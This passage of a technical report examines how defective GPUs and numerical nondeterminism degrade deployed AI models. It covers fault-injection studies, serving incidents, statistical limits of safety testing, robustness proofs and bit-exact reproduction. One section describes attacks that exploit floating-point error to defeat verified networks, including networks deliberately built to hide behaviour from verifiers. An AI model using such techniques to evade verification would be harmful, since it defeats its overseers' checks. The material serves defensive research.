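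Ordinary numerical noise can change as many answers as a flipped bit. When Yamamoto and Matsuura changed only which requests the GPU processed together, 11% of the Python programs changed, but none became wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, the same change made 1.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a flipped bit. Counting changed answers therefore greatly exaggerates the damage from faulty hardware, and even a count of wrong answers needs to be compared with runs without a fault.

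Almost all the harm occurred on questions the model was already unsure about. The researchers asked the model each question 16 times without flipping any bits, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and called a question fragile if at least one answer was wrong. Only 11% of the trivia questions were fragile, but they accounted for all 204 harmful cases. Half of the multiple-choice questions were fragile, and they accounted for 95% of the harm.

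Another test used a system prompt with an instruction not to give medical advice. With 11 of the 30 flips, the model began with the required refusal but then made a medical claim, such as linking a stiff neck to the user's pillow. This happened on only two of the 100 medical requests, and the refusals for both were already fragile. The flips seem to have caused these fragile refusals to fail rather than removed the rule in general.

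The damage grows with the number of requests that read the block. If 10,000 requests resembled the multiple-choice questions and the model would normally get all of them right, one flip would make about 380 answers wrong. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite records from a large cloud provider in which the software stopped reusing 99% of cached blocks within 97 seconds, but kept reusing some system prompts for up to 20 hours. A conversation already under way is somewhat safer, because the software stored its earlier turns before the flip. On the trivia questions, the flip did about half as much harm to requests from such conversations.

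The wrong answers mostly looked like ordinary mistakes. About half of those on the multiple-choice questions broke the required format, which software could detect, but every harmed answer on the other tasks followed the required format. Yamamoto and Matsuura therefore recommend checking the stored block instead of the answers. In earlier work, they computed a checksum when the software first stored a block and verified it before each use. The check caught all 120 flips they tried, raised no false alarms and hardly slowed the system. They proposed a fix to vLLM's maintainers, who declined it because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments.

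ECC would normally correct a single flipped bit without such a checksum, but neither helps if a defective chip computed the values wrongly. Every request that reads the block would then start from wrong values, even if the chip made no further errors.

### Which errors matter most

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, looked beyond the cache to the rest of the model. They tested three open models with about 4 to 9 billion weights on 13 sets of questions. For each answer, they flipped one bit in either a weight or the result of a calculation. They also varied whether the flip occurred while the model was reading the prompt, producing its first token, or adding the other tokens one by one.

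The table gives the average accuracy of the three models on yes/no questions and on programming problems.

| Flipped bit | Yes/no questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 42.4% |
| In a calculation, while reading the prompt | 82.8% | 40.2% |
| In a calculation, for the first token | 79.5% | 38.5% |
| In a calculation, for a later token | 83.7% | 42.0% |
| In a weight, while reading the prompt | 82.1% | 38.2% |
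| In a weight, for the first token | 83.1% | 37.4% |
| In a weight, for a later token | 83.7% | 41.9% |

The first token of a yes/no answer is the answer, so an error after that point can't affect the score. Programs are longer, and a later error could matter more than the table suggests, because some of the flips came after the model had finished the useful part of its answer. The researchers also injected errors at every fourth token of a single math problem. Most positions made no difference, but errors at two of them lowered accuracy by up to 10%. They think the later reasoning depended on these tokens, as it would on a number used in the next calculation.

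Which bit flipped mattered more than when it flipped. These models used float16, which has five exponent bits to bfloat16's eight. On the yes/no questions, one model's accuracy fell from 84% to 63% when bit 14 flipped, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, but stayed above 80% when any other bit flipped. Flipping bit 14 in float16 turns 0.75 into 49,152, a large error but far smaller than the same flip produces in bfloat16. Huang and colleagues found that models recovered best from errors when they used integers, followed by float16 and 32-bit numbers, and worst with bfloat16.

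The models also corrected many errors as their layers rescaled and combined the numbers. Errors in the last three or four layers did more harm, though only by one or two percentage points, because little calculation was left to correct them. The most sensitive operation in the last layer was the one that condenses a long list of numbers into a shorter one. An error there cut one model's accuracy on the yes/no questions from 84% to 77%.

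Flips in the KV cache seemed fairly harmless in these experiments, lowering accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points on average. But each flip affected only one answer, whereas in a shared block the same small loss would recur with every request. The effect also varied widely between layers. In one model, accuracy was 82.5% with flips in layer 8's part of the cache and 73.3% with flips in layer 9's.

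Huang and colleagues suggest computing the first token twice and starting again if the two results differ. This detected 82% of the errors that lowered accuracy, and it increased the wait for the first token by 3.4%. It missed some errors in the cache because both calculations read the same wrong values. It would also miss errors from a defective chip that makes the same mistake both times.

Neither study used a real defective chip. Flipping one bit per answer could overstate or greatly understate the errors such a chip causes. If a server handles ten requests per second, the lowest error rate among Alibaba's defective processors (one error every 100 minutes) would affect one request in 60,000, while a rate of 300 errors per minute could affect half of all requests.

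### One defective chip in a large fleet

A popular model runs as many separate copies, each on its own small group of chips, and a router sends each request to one of them. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and one contains a defective GPU that lowers its accuracy from 90% to 60%. Accuracy across the whole service falls to 89.97%. If the company scores 10,000 random requests, chance typically moves the result by about 0.3 percentage points, ten times as much as the fault does. But requests sent to the faulty copy get wrong answers four times as often as other requests.

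The company would be much more likely to find the defective copy if it tested each copy separately. With 100 questions per copy, chance typically moves a score by three points, so a copy at 60% would stand out. If a subtler fault left the copy at 89%, the company would need around 8,000 questions for that copy, or 8 million for the whole fleet, to distinguish the fault reasonably well from chance. The test questions would also have to trigger the fault.

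Who is affected depends on how the router assigns messages to copies of the model. Suppose one copy in 1,000 is defective. If the router picks a copy at random for every message, a person who sends 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of reaching the defective copy at least once. But it's often faster to keep a conversation on the same copy, because its KV cache is already there. In that case, one conversation in 1,000 runs entirely on the defective copy. The affected user can't easily tell a faulty chip from a model that is bad at the task, and other people who ask the same question will probably get a normal answer.

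OpenAI had a real case of a faulty machine, though the fault was in an ordinary processor rather than a GPU. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes in the data services that OpenAI's models search while answering questions. According to InfoQ (2026), the engineers analyzed a year of core dumps, the snapshots of memory that a program leaves when it crashes. They found that the crashes, which had looked like one problem, were two separate problems. One group of crashes came from a single region and began on a clear date, and the engineers traced it to one machine whose processor silently computed wrong results. Those crashes stopped once they removed the machine.

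The engineers could count crashes. Meta uses the same idea in a tool called Hardware Sentinel, which looks for processor cores where programs fail unusually often. Meta says the tool outperforms its testing-based methods by 41%. But a GPU that only makes a model's answers slightly worse leaves no core dumps to count.

OpenAI had weaker evidence when users complained in 2025 that Codex, its programming agent, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the main product metrics had shown no problem. The team extended its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. It also tested each type of hardware, found slightly worse performance on some older machines, and removed them. This shows that a service can look normal overall while some of its hardware gives worse answers. It isn't evidence of defective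 chips, because Tibo doesn't say why the older machines performed worse.

### Weeks of degraded answers from Claude

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers for several weeks. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes this to three faults in software and configuration. The incident is a well-documented example of how long a silent fault can last in a deployed model, but it is not evidence of how often hardware fails.

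The first fault began on August 5, when the router started sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic made this misrouting much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4.

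For the first 24 days, the problem affected roughly one request in 125. The defective copy in the example above would handle one in 1,000. If its answers were only slightly worse, it could plausibly go unnoticed for longer than Anthropic's fault did.

The other two faults began in late August and made the model choose the wrong tokens. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other came from the compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for Google's TPUs, and sometimes made the software exclude the most probable token. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault changed depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Because this software fault and two of ByteDance's defective GPUs behaved similarly, an error that comes and goes is not good evidence of a hardware fault.

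A sudden change of language can also come from either a software bug or a hardware fault. A software bug made Codex switch languages in the middle of some answers, and one of the models in Huang and colleagues' fault experiments sometimes switched from English to Chinese.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its tests were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults also had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. *Model output quality* (2025), on Anthropic's status page, credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the faults. The company has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. This should also help detect defective chips, if the tests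 reach every copy of the model.

Claude Code got worse again in early 2026, and the causes were also in software. This time, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company could immediately confirm that the service that runs the models was unaffected.

### Finding the step that went wrong

An engineer can know that answers have got worse without knowing which of thousands of operations is responsible. In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 90 silent errors from the public bug reports of vLLM and SGLang, another serving program. One error lowered a model's score on a standard test by nearly 30%, and developers misdiagnosed it for months. In one example, the faulty version correctly worked out the prices of three items as $15, $3 and $2, but then added 15 + 15 + 15.

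Developers often look for such errors by running the same prompt on a slower but trusted version of the software and comparing the intermediate results. This is tedious because the two versions divide the work differently. For example, one may calculate queries, keys and values in three operations and the other in one. Ekka automates the comparison by using a language model to read both programs, match the corresponding parts, and write code that puts their results into the same form.

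Ekka then has to distinguish errors from rounding. It runs the trusted version twice, once in the usual low precision and once in high precision, and calculates this ratio for each part of the model:

error ratio = (distance of the tested result from the high-precision result) / (distance of the trusted low-precision result from the high-precision result)

Suppose rounding alone moves the trusted result by 0.02. If the tested result differs from the trusted one by 0.021, the ratio of the two differences is about 1, and rounding explains the difference. If it differs by 0.2, the ratio is 10. Ekka searches for the first part of the model where the ratio rises above 1.5 and stays high. In Gu and colleagues' tests, 99% of the correct parts had ratios below about 1.4, while the faulty parts had ratios from 3 to more than 1,000.

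In trials on 17 known errors, Ekka's first attempt included the faulty part among its top three suspects 80% of the time. Each diagnosis cost about $30. Ekka also diagnosed four unsolved errors, and the developers confirmed those diagnoses.

All these errors came from software. Gu and colleagues say Ekka is less suitable for hardware corruption because it needs a difference that appears reliably. A chip that gives a wrong result once in a million calculations would probably behave normally during diagnosis. For a more regular defect, an engineer could compare the suspect machine with a healthy one, as ByteDance does in training, but most serving software isn't deterministic by default.

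### Why training rates don't transfer

No company appears to have published a count of silent errors from the chips that serve its AI models. Meta's estimate of one fault per thousand devices is a general figure, not specific to serving. In the same post, Meta says that such errors can affect thousands of users and that finding a small one can take hundreds of engineers. Meta also describes a method that records the normal range of each neuron's output and checks for values outside that range, but gives no error rate from using it.

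Fault rates from training are a poor substitute for rates measured in serving. The counts at Meta, Google and ByteDance depend heavily on how each company looked for errors, and there are fewer ways to look in serving. For example, Altenbernd and colleagues detected harmful faults in training from sudden changes in the size of the weight updates, but a deployed model has no weight updates. Operators would probably find fewer faults in a serving fleet than in a training fleet with the same defects.

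Chips also do different work in training and in serving. Training keeps them busy for weeks with similar calculations, while the load on a serving fleet rises and falls with demand, which changes the chips' temperature and voltage. Serving often uses other number formats and has no backward pass. Since many defects appear only with certain operations, numbers or temperatures, a GPU could fail in training and work correctly in serving, or the other way round. Some companies also serve models on different types of chip from those they train on.

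Suppose GPUs in a serving fleet became faulty at the rate ByteDance found in training, one per 2.7 million GPU-hours. A fleet of 100,000 GPUs would gain about one faulty GPU a day. If the operator found each one within a day, about one would be in service at any time. If finding each one took a month, as with Anthropic's routing fault, there would be about 27. With eight GPUs per copy of the model, the copies containing those 27 would handle around 0.2% of all requests.

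## What tests and proofs made before deployment guarantee on faulty hardware

A company can test how a model behaves before releasing it. For a small network, engineers can sometimes also prove what it will do. Carmakers have to show that their hardware rarely fails. All three guarantees depend on assumptions about the machine that a defective chip can violate.

### Counting trials without a failure

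Suppose a company wants to show that its model gives a dangerous answer in fewer than one in 1,000 requests. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the company needs enough trials for this chance to fall to 5%, which is about 3/p trials. A rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials, and a rate of one in a million takes about three million.

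Public safety tests are much smaller than that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. If a model answers all 2,100 safely, its rate of harmful answers is probably below one in 700, but the test can't establish a much lower rate. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests would get a perfect score on a set of 313 prompts 73% of the time.

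*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large-scale use can make unlikely events eventually certain, so rare failures matter in popular models. At a billion requests a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about a thousand times a day.

The calculation also assumes that every trial samples the same system. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate such limits for a single prompt, assuming that the model's weights are fixed and the samples are independent. In one example, they saw no harmful answers at one setting for the randomness of the output, but four at a higher setting. A test that finds no harmful answers therefore applies only to the configuration tested, including the chips.

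### Testing the model on only a few chips

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, ten of which are defective, and tests its model on eight chips picked at random. The chance that all eight are healthy is 0.999<sup>8</sup>, or about 99%. Running three million prompts on them doesn't change that chance, because the company has still sampled only eight chips. It would have to test about 2,600 chips to have a 95% chance of including at least one defective chip.

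The 10,000 chips could run 1,250 copies of the model, at eight chips per copy. If the ten defective chips are all in different copies, those copies handle 0.8% of requests. Suppose each of those copies gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 requests. Faulty hardware then causes eight dangerous answers per million requests across the whole service, even though the test seemed to show a rate below one in a million.

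The company could avoid this by spreading the same three million prompts evenly over all 1,250 copies. It would then expect to see about 24 dangerous answers. But the test would still miss faults that its conditions don't trigger, and chips that become defective later.

### What a robustness proof states

A test covers only the inputs that someone tried, while a proof can cover every input in a whole region. Much of this work concerns the robustness of image classifiers. A proof of robustness states that a network gives the same label to every image within some distance ε of a given image x:

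for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, label(x′) = label(x)

One way to prove that a network's label stays the same for all images close to a given one is to calculate a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how quickly the network's scores can change as the image changes. Suppose a network labels an image as a 7, and the score for 7 is 0.9 ahead of the next best. If that lead can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, then within a distance of 0.3 it can shrink by at most 0.6, so every image in that region is also labeled a 7. The proof covers all of these images without testing them one by one.

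Most proofs made before deployment treat the network as a mathematical function with unlimited precision, but the deployed program rounds. For example, 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> gives 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit, which can't represent 2<sup>24</sup> + 1. Rounding can also break a function's general properties. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that SoftSign, a function some networks use, sometimes decreases in 32-bit arithmetic, although in theory it never does.

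### Counterexamples to proved results

Jia and Rinard (2020) used this gap to attack verified networks in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They started with an image on which a verifier (a program that searches for such proofs) had certified the network as robust, and dimmed the image until the network only just passed. Then they found the image in the surrounding region that came closest to getting a different label, and made tiny random changes to it until the deployed program's label changed.

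Tests with 64 images on each of five implementations of the same type of calculation produced counterexamples to proved properties in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation with the largest rounding errors, a fast GPU method, failed for 32 of the 64 images, and the other four failed for between 8 and 18 each. The same network can therefore satisfy a proved property with one piece of software and violate it with another, even when the hardware has no faults.

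In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave differently on different machines. One network contains a neuron that calculates 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup>. The result differs between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, which makes the network label 98.11% of test images correctly in one format and 0.11% in the other.

Other networks in the study behaved differently depending on the order of additions. One was 98.11% accurate when a GPU processed ten images at a time with a common software library, and 0.11% accurate when the same GPU processed them one at a time. The researchers tested ten set-ups of well-known verifiers, and all ten missed both the hidden behavior that depended on precision and the hardest version that depended on order. That hardest version never appeared in the eight environments they tried.

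An honest developer wouldn't build such a network, but ordinary ones might have the same problem. Murray (2026) tested this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using three image classifiers and a verifier that calculated exactly. A search found no false certificates for ordinary test images at the distances normally used for these classifiers. It found them only at distances of about two millionths or less, which have no practical importance.

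Murray then rigged the networks. In the handwritten-digit network, Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer and canceled its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,000.3 becomes 1,000,000.3125, and subtracting the million leaves 0.3125 instead of 0.3. The network's accuracy hardly changed, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now false. The other two rigged networks had 204 and 370 false certificates. These are minimums because the search could have missed some.

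Murray also developed a check that allows for rounding. In the example with the 7, the lead of 0.9 would have to exceed 0.6 plus the largest possible effect of rounding. On five of six networks, this check certified only slightly fewer images than one that ignores rounding, but on the sixth it certified 27 percentage points fewer. It certified nothing with 16-bit numbers and doesn't yet cover the specialized operations of AI accelerators, so it can't be applied directly to the chips and number formats that large language models typically use.

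Even this stricter check assumes that the chip rounds every result correctly, which limits each rounding error to a known maximum. Errors from a defect have no known maximum, and no reasonable allowance for rounding would cover the ByteDance GPU that sometimes returned nearly zero instead of a huge negative number.

### Proofs that allow for flipped bits

Some proofs hold even when some bits are wrong. The simplest case is a network whose weights are all +1 or −1. Suppose a neuron multiplies each input, also +1 or −1, by its weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the total is positive. Flipping a weight changes the total by 2. If the total is 7, flipping three weights still leaves it at 1 or more, so the output can't change. *Towards Explainable Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) proves a general version of this rule.

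*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers networks with ordinary integer weights. Flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight can change it from 85 to −43. The paper's tool, BFAVerifier, tries to prove that a network's answer stays the same throughout a region of inputs even if up to four bits flip in any one weight.

In one set of tests, checking every possible bit flip separately took about 488 GPU-hours. BFAVerifier instead treats a weight as a range covering all the values it could take, and calculates how much the output could change. This took about 15 GPU-hours. If the range is too wide to give a conclusive result, the tool uses an exact but slower solver.

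The researchers applied the tool to small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Of 165 tasks, it proved that 14 had no damaging flip, found a damaging flip in 133 and ran out of time on 18. On average, flips in at least 98% of the weights were provably harmless, but one vulnerable weight makes a proof impossible. The tool did better on a network with about 130,000 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits, proving 296 of 360 tasks.

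These methods are far from covering a large language model. An 8-billion-parameter model is about 60,000 times as large as that digit network. Allowing two parameters to change at once would also be much harder, since even the digit network has 8.4 billion pairs of parameters. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that the main formal proof techniques still work only on small networks. Murray mentions one kind of robustness check that now scales to a billion parameters, but it assumes exact arithmetic.

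BFAVerifier also covers only errors in stored parameters, not those a defective multiplier makes when the weights are correct. The available proofs therefore mostly cover flipped bits in memory, which error-correcting code (ECC) already handles well.

### Failures per billion hours in cars

Safety engineers assume that hardware will sometimes fail, and set a limit on how often. They measure the failure rate in FIT (failures in time), the number of failures per billion hours of operation. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, has four safety classes, from A to D. According to *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024), a chipset in class D, which covers airbags and antilock brakes, should stay below 10 FIT. The limit is 100 FIT for classes B and C, which cover brake lights and active suspension.

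A rate of 10 FIT is one failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,000 years of continuous operation. By the rule of 3/p, demonstrating it through testing would take 300 million hours without a failure. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made a similar argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Engineers therefore usually estimate such rates from a chip's parts. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021) uses this formula:

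FIT = sum over all parts of (size × share of bit flips that cause a silent error × rate of bit flips)

Suppose a chip has 8 megabits of unprotected memory, each megabit has 500 bit flips per billion hours, and 1% of flips cause a silent error. The memory then contributes 8 × 500 × 0.01 = 40 silent errors per billion hours (40 FIT), four times the class D limit for the whole chipset. Adding ECC would prevent most of these errors. The part of a chip that runs AI is allowed only a fraction of the chipset's limit. In the 2024 study, Arm's Ethos-U55 missed the class D target because of silent errors alone.

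Carmakers can also use lockstep, in which two processors run the same instructions and a circuit continually compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, the system can restart or switch to a safe state. Lockstep can catch errors from a defective multiplier, which ECC can't. However, it needs twice the processing hardware, and it misses identical errors in both processors, such as those caused by a shared design flaw.

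Tests show less about a pair of processors if the two may share errors. Suppose each processor completes a million trials without a failure, so its failure rate is probably below three in a million. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same trial is below about nine in a trillion. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a more cautious limit for failures that may be related: 3 divided by the total number of trials, here two million, or 1.5 in a million. Most of the apparent benefit of having two processors comes from assuming that they fail independently.

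### Why the rate for GPUs isn't comparable

ByteDance found 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, or about 370 FIT per GPU. This is 37 times the limit for class D, but the two figures count different things, so these GPUs are not necessarily 37 times too unreliable for a car.

The limit for cars applies to dangerous failures that remain despite protections such as lockstep. ByteDance counted faulty chips whether or not their errors did harm, and its GPUs did not run in lockstep. If lockstep prevented harm from 97.3% of such faults, a rate of 370 FIT would fall to 10 FIT.

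The causes of the errors can differ too. Estimates for safety-critical chips often deal with particle strikes on healthy hardware, as in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (Hari, Rech and colleagues, 2020). ByteDance's errors seem to have come mainly from lasting defects. A chip could meet its target for particle strikes and still have a defect that the estimate didn't cover.

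ByteDance also counted each faulty GPU once, however many wrong results it produced. That makes sense for a company that wants to know how many GPUs to replace. In a car, one wrong result at the wrong moment could cause an accident, while thousands of others might have no effect.

ByteDance's data couldn't have shown a rate as low as 10 FIT. Even if ByteDance had found no faulty GPUs in 35 million hours, the data would have shown with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 86 FIT.

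### When ordinary model errors matter more

In most current uses, models probably make far more mistakes than faulty hardware does. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), about 5.5% of answers were safety failures, even with the randomness of the output set to zero. In the example of the 10,000 chips, faulty hardware caused eight dangerous answers per million requests, a rate about 7,000 times lower. The comparison is rough because the study's prompts tested safety and everyday requests would probably cause fewer failures, but the gap is probably large enough to allow for that difference.

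Slightly more reliable chips would make little difference to people who use a model to draft text, answer everyday questions, or write code that someone will review and test, because they already have to allow for frequent mistakes. A developer would usually do better to spend money on improving the model than on more reliable chips.

The reply doesn't work if the guarantee is much stricter than the model's usual error rate. A company that promises fewer than one dangerous answer in a million can't ignore hardware that causes eight in a million. The reply also doesn't work for a small network with a proof, such as one that helps aircraft avoid collisions. If the proof rules out wrong answers over some range of inputs, faulty hardware is one of the main ways the network could still give a wrong answer in that range.

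It also doesn't cover the ordinary software around a model, such as a program that checks whether an AI agent has permission to delete a file. Operators add such checks because they expect them to be much more reliable than the model. If a defective processor makes the check approve everything, it also lets through the model's own mistakes. Lockstep could help here and would add little computation, since a permission check needs far less than the model does.

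## Reproducing a model's output bit for bit

The simplest check for a hardware fault is to run the same computation twice and compare the results. ByteDance made this check possible in training by keeping the order of every calculation fixed. A deployed model's output is harder to reproduce, because the model often gives different answers to the same prompt even on chips without faults.

### Eighty answers to one prompt

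*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes an experiment in which a language model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers. The software always chose the highest-scoring token, so random sampling did not cause the differences.

Thinking Machines Lab points out that text-generation software almost never has GPU cores add their parts to a shared total in the order they finish. That order can vary between runs and change the rounding, so people often blame the GPU's parallel cores when a model's output varies. But multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same bits every time.

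The cause is the batch size, the number of requests the GPU processes together. With many requests, each core can calculate a whole sum by itself. With few requests, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines their results.

Splitting a sum changes the order of addition, which is what made the four-digit calculator return 1000 in one case and 1001 in the other. The blog post shows the same effect on a real GPU. It multiplies one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. The other rows should make no difference, but one of the first row's results changed by about 1,669. (The numbers were large. Each result was a sum of 4,096 products of up to a million.)

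A server that received the same requests at the same times would give the same answers. But users can't control what other people send, so the answers they get vary. This also happens on ordinary processors and on Google's TPUs, and it explains why some of the Python programs in Yamamoto and Matsuura's experiment changed without a bit flip. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the number and version of the GPUs can change answers too, especially in models that reason at length.

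### Keeping the order of addition fixed

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for matrix multiplication, attention, and a step that rescales the numbers between layers, because all three add up long lists of numbers. The new kernels are "batch-invariant", which means they add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 runs with the new kernels gave the same answer.

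The new kernels leave some cores idle when there are few requests. In one test from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, they increased a job's running time from 26 seconds to 42, or by 62%. SGLang's developers later reduced the overhead to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

The Chinese company DeepSeek has since built batch-invariant kernels into the software that trains and runs its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls the overhead minimal overall and negligible for generating text, but gives no percentage.

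DeepSeek wrote two kernels for attention. The first handles each text on a single processing unit of the GPU, which is efficient as long as there are enough texts to keep every unit busy. When only a few texts remain, the second kernel spreads each one over several units but adds the numbers in exactly the same order as the first. For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek mostly stopped splitting sums and made up for the lost speed with other optimizations. Much of the original 62% slowdown was therefore probably due to early software, and reproducing outputs exactly need not be that slow.

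An operator can also limit the overhead to requests that need exact repeats. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text with the usual fast method, checks it with calculations in a fixed order, and rolls back if the two disagree. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the ordinary kernels but always gives them batches of the same size and layout. Image generators have the same problem, but *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports no known equivalent fix tested on them.

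A "deterministic" setting doesn't always produce exact repeats. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested these settings in vLLM and SGLang by running the same prompts alone and in batches of different sizes, then comparing the model's scores for the next token bit by bit. The table shows how many of 296 comparisons matched exactly. vLLM and SGLang both used FlashAttention 3 as their attention software in all these tests.

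| Serving software | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | 177 | 70 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 | 193 |
| SGLang, normal | 156 | 81 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 | 206 |
| Vosti | 296 | 296 |

In some layers, Gemma's attention covers only recent tokens. FlashAttention 3 uses the length of the texts in the whole batch to decide how to handle this limit, so other people's requests can still affect the result. Vosti, the researchers' own serving program, comes with a computer-checked proof that batching and caching don't change its results, and its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It is slower than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang and so far runs on only one GPU.

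The quickest way to repeat an old answer is to give the model the prompt and the finished answer together, so that it processes all the tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. But in another of their tests, on the Llama model, vLLM's normal mode gave exactly the same scores both ways at only 53 of 384 positions. To get the same bits, the operator may have to generate the answer again token by token.

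### Recording the conditions

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, leaves the serving software as it is and records whatever affects the rounding. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper lists five things to record:

- the model of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format the operator uses
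- the way the operator divides the model among several chips
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step

Usually only the batch size changes while the model is running, so the operator has to save just one extra whole number per step.

Cankaya tested this on rented NVIDIA GPUs with vLLM and another common program, mostly using prompts of about 10,000 tokens. When these conditions stayed the same, repeated runs gave identical bits. A100s from two cloud companies matched exactly, and H100s matched the newer H200. But an A40 didn't match an A100, although both are from NVIDIA's Ampere generation. Updating NVIDIA's software from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal numbers by 1% to 5%, while updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing.

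Changing the batch size didn't always change the result. Batches of four and five sometimes gave the same result, and batch size made no difference when the model processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The content of the other requests never affected the result.

The lengths of the other texts might still matter, though, as the Gemma tests suggest. Qin and colleagues also found that vLLM's normal mode often gave different results when it reused stored keys and values instead of recomputing them. Only 3 of 14 comparisons on the Llama model matched. Recording one number per step is therefore probably not enough for a busy server. The operator might also have to record the lengths of the other texts and which stored results the software reused. Cankaya partly addresses this by recommending that operators record text lengths whenever a step combines reading prompts with generating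 text.

The method fails if a kernel uses atomic addition, in which each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of the additions then depends on tiny timing differences that vary with memory traffic, clock speed and temperature, so the operator can't practically record that order. Cankaya found this problem in a kernel that converts compressed integer weights back into ordinary numbers. A compressed version of Qwen3 8B gave different results from run to run with this kernel, but identical results with another. The results of a larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, also varied between runs, for a similar reason. Training software uses atomic addition more often, but deterministic alternatives exist.

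### Two GPUs, two results

Even when two chips both work correctly, they may not agree. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give this example:

65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The exact answer is 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 returns 0.0020, but its L40S returns 0.

A result of 0 is possible because tensor cores line up the products before adding them, as in column addition, and keep only a limited number of digits. Next to 65,504, the smallest amount they can keep is about 0.002, so they truncate each 0.001 to zero. The two large numbers then cancel, leaving 0. A chip that cancels the large numbers first keeps the small ones and gets 0.002.

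However, Hawkeye describes the A100 and the L40S as having the same kind of circuit, which should return 0 on both. The difference in this example may therefore come from software that added the numbers in a different order. The H100 is a clearer case of a hardware difference. An A100 adds the first eight products and then adds the next eight to the result, while an H100 adds all 16 at once. Suppose the first two products are 65,504 and −65,504, the ninth is 0.0001, and the rest are zero. The A100 cancels the large numbers first and returns 0.0001. The H100 drops the 0.0001 because it is too small relative to 65,504, and returns 0.

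Badash and colleagues worked out these rules by running chosen numbers through the chips. In one test, they added 1, −1 and a third number, making the third number smaller until it disappeared from the result. They then wrote a program that follows the same rules on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the GPUs' exactly in 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices, but they haven't yet applied it to a complete model.

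### Reproducing GPU rounding on an ordinary processor

Cankaya built an emulator that reproduces the output of a complete model, Qwen3 4B, bit for bit. An ordinary processor normally rounds after every addition, whereas a tensor core lines up a group of products, cuts off the extra digits, and adds what remains. The emulator copies the tensor core's steps using whole numbers.

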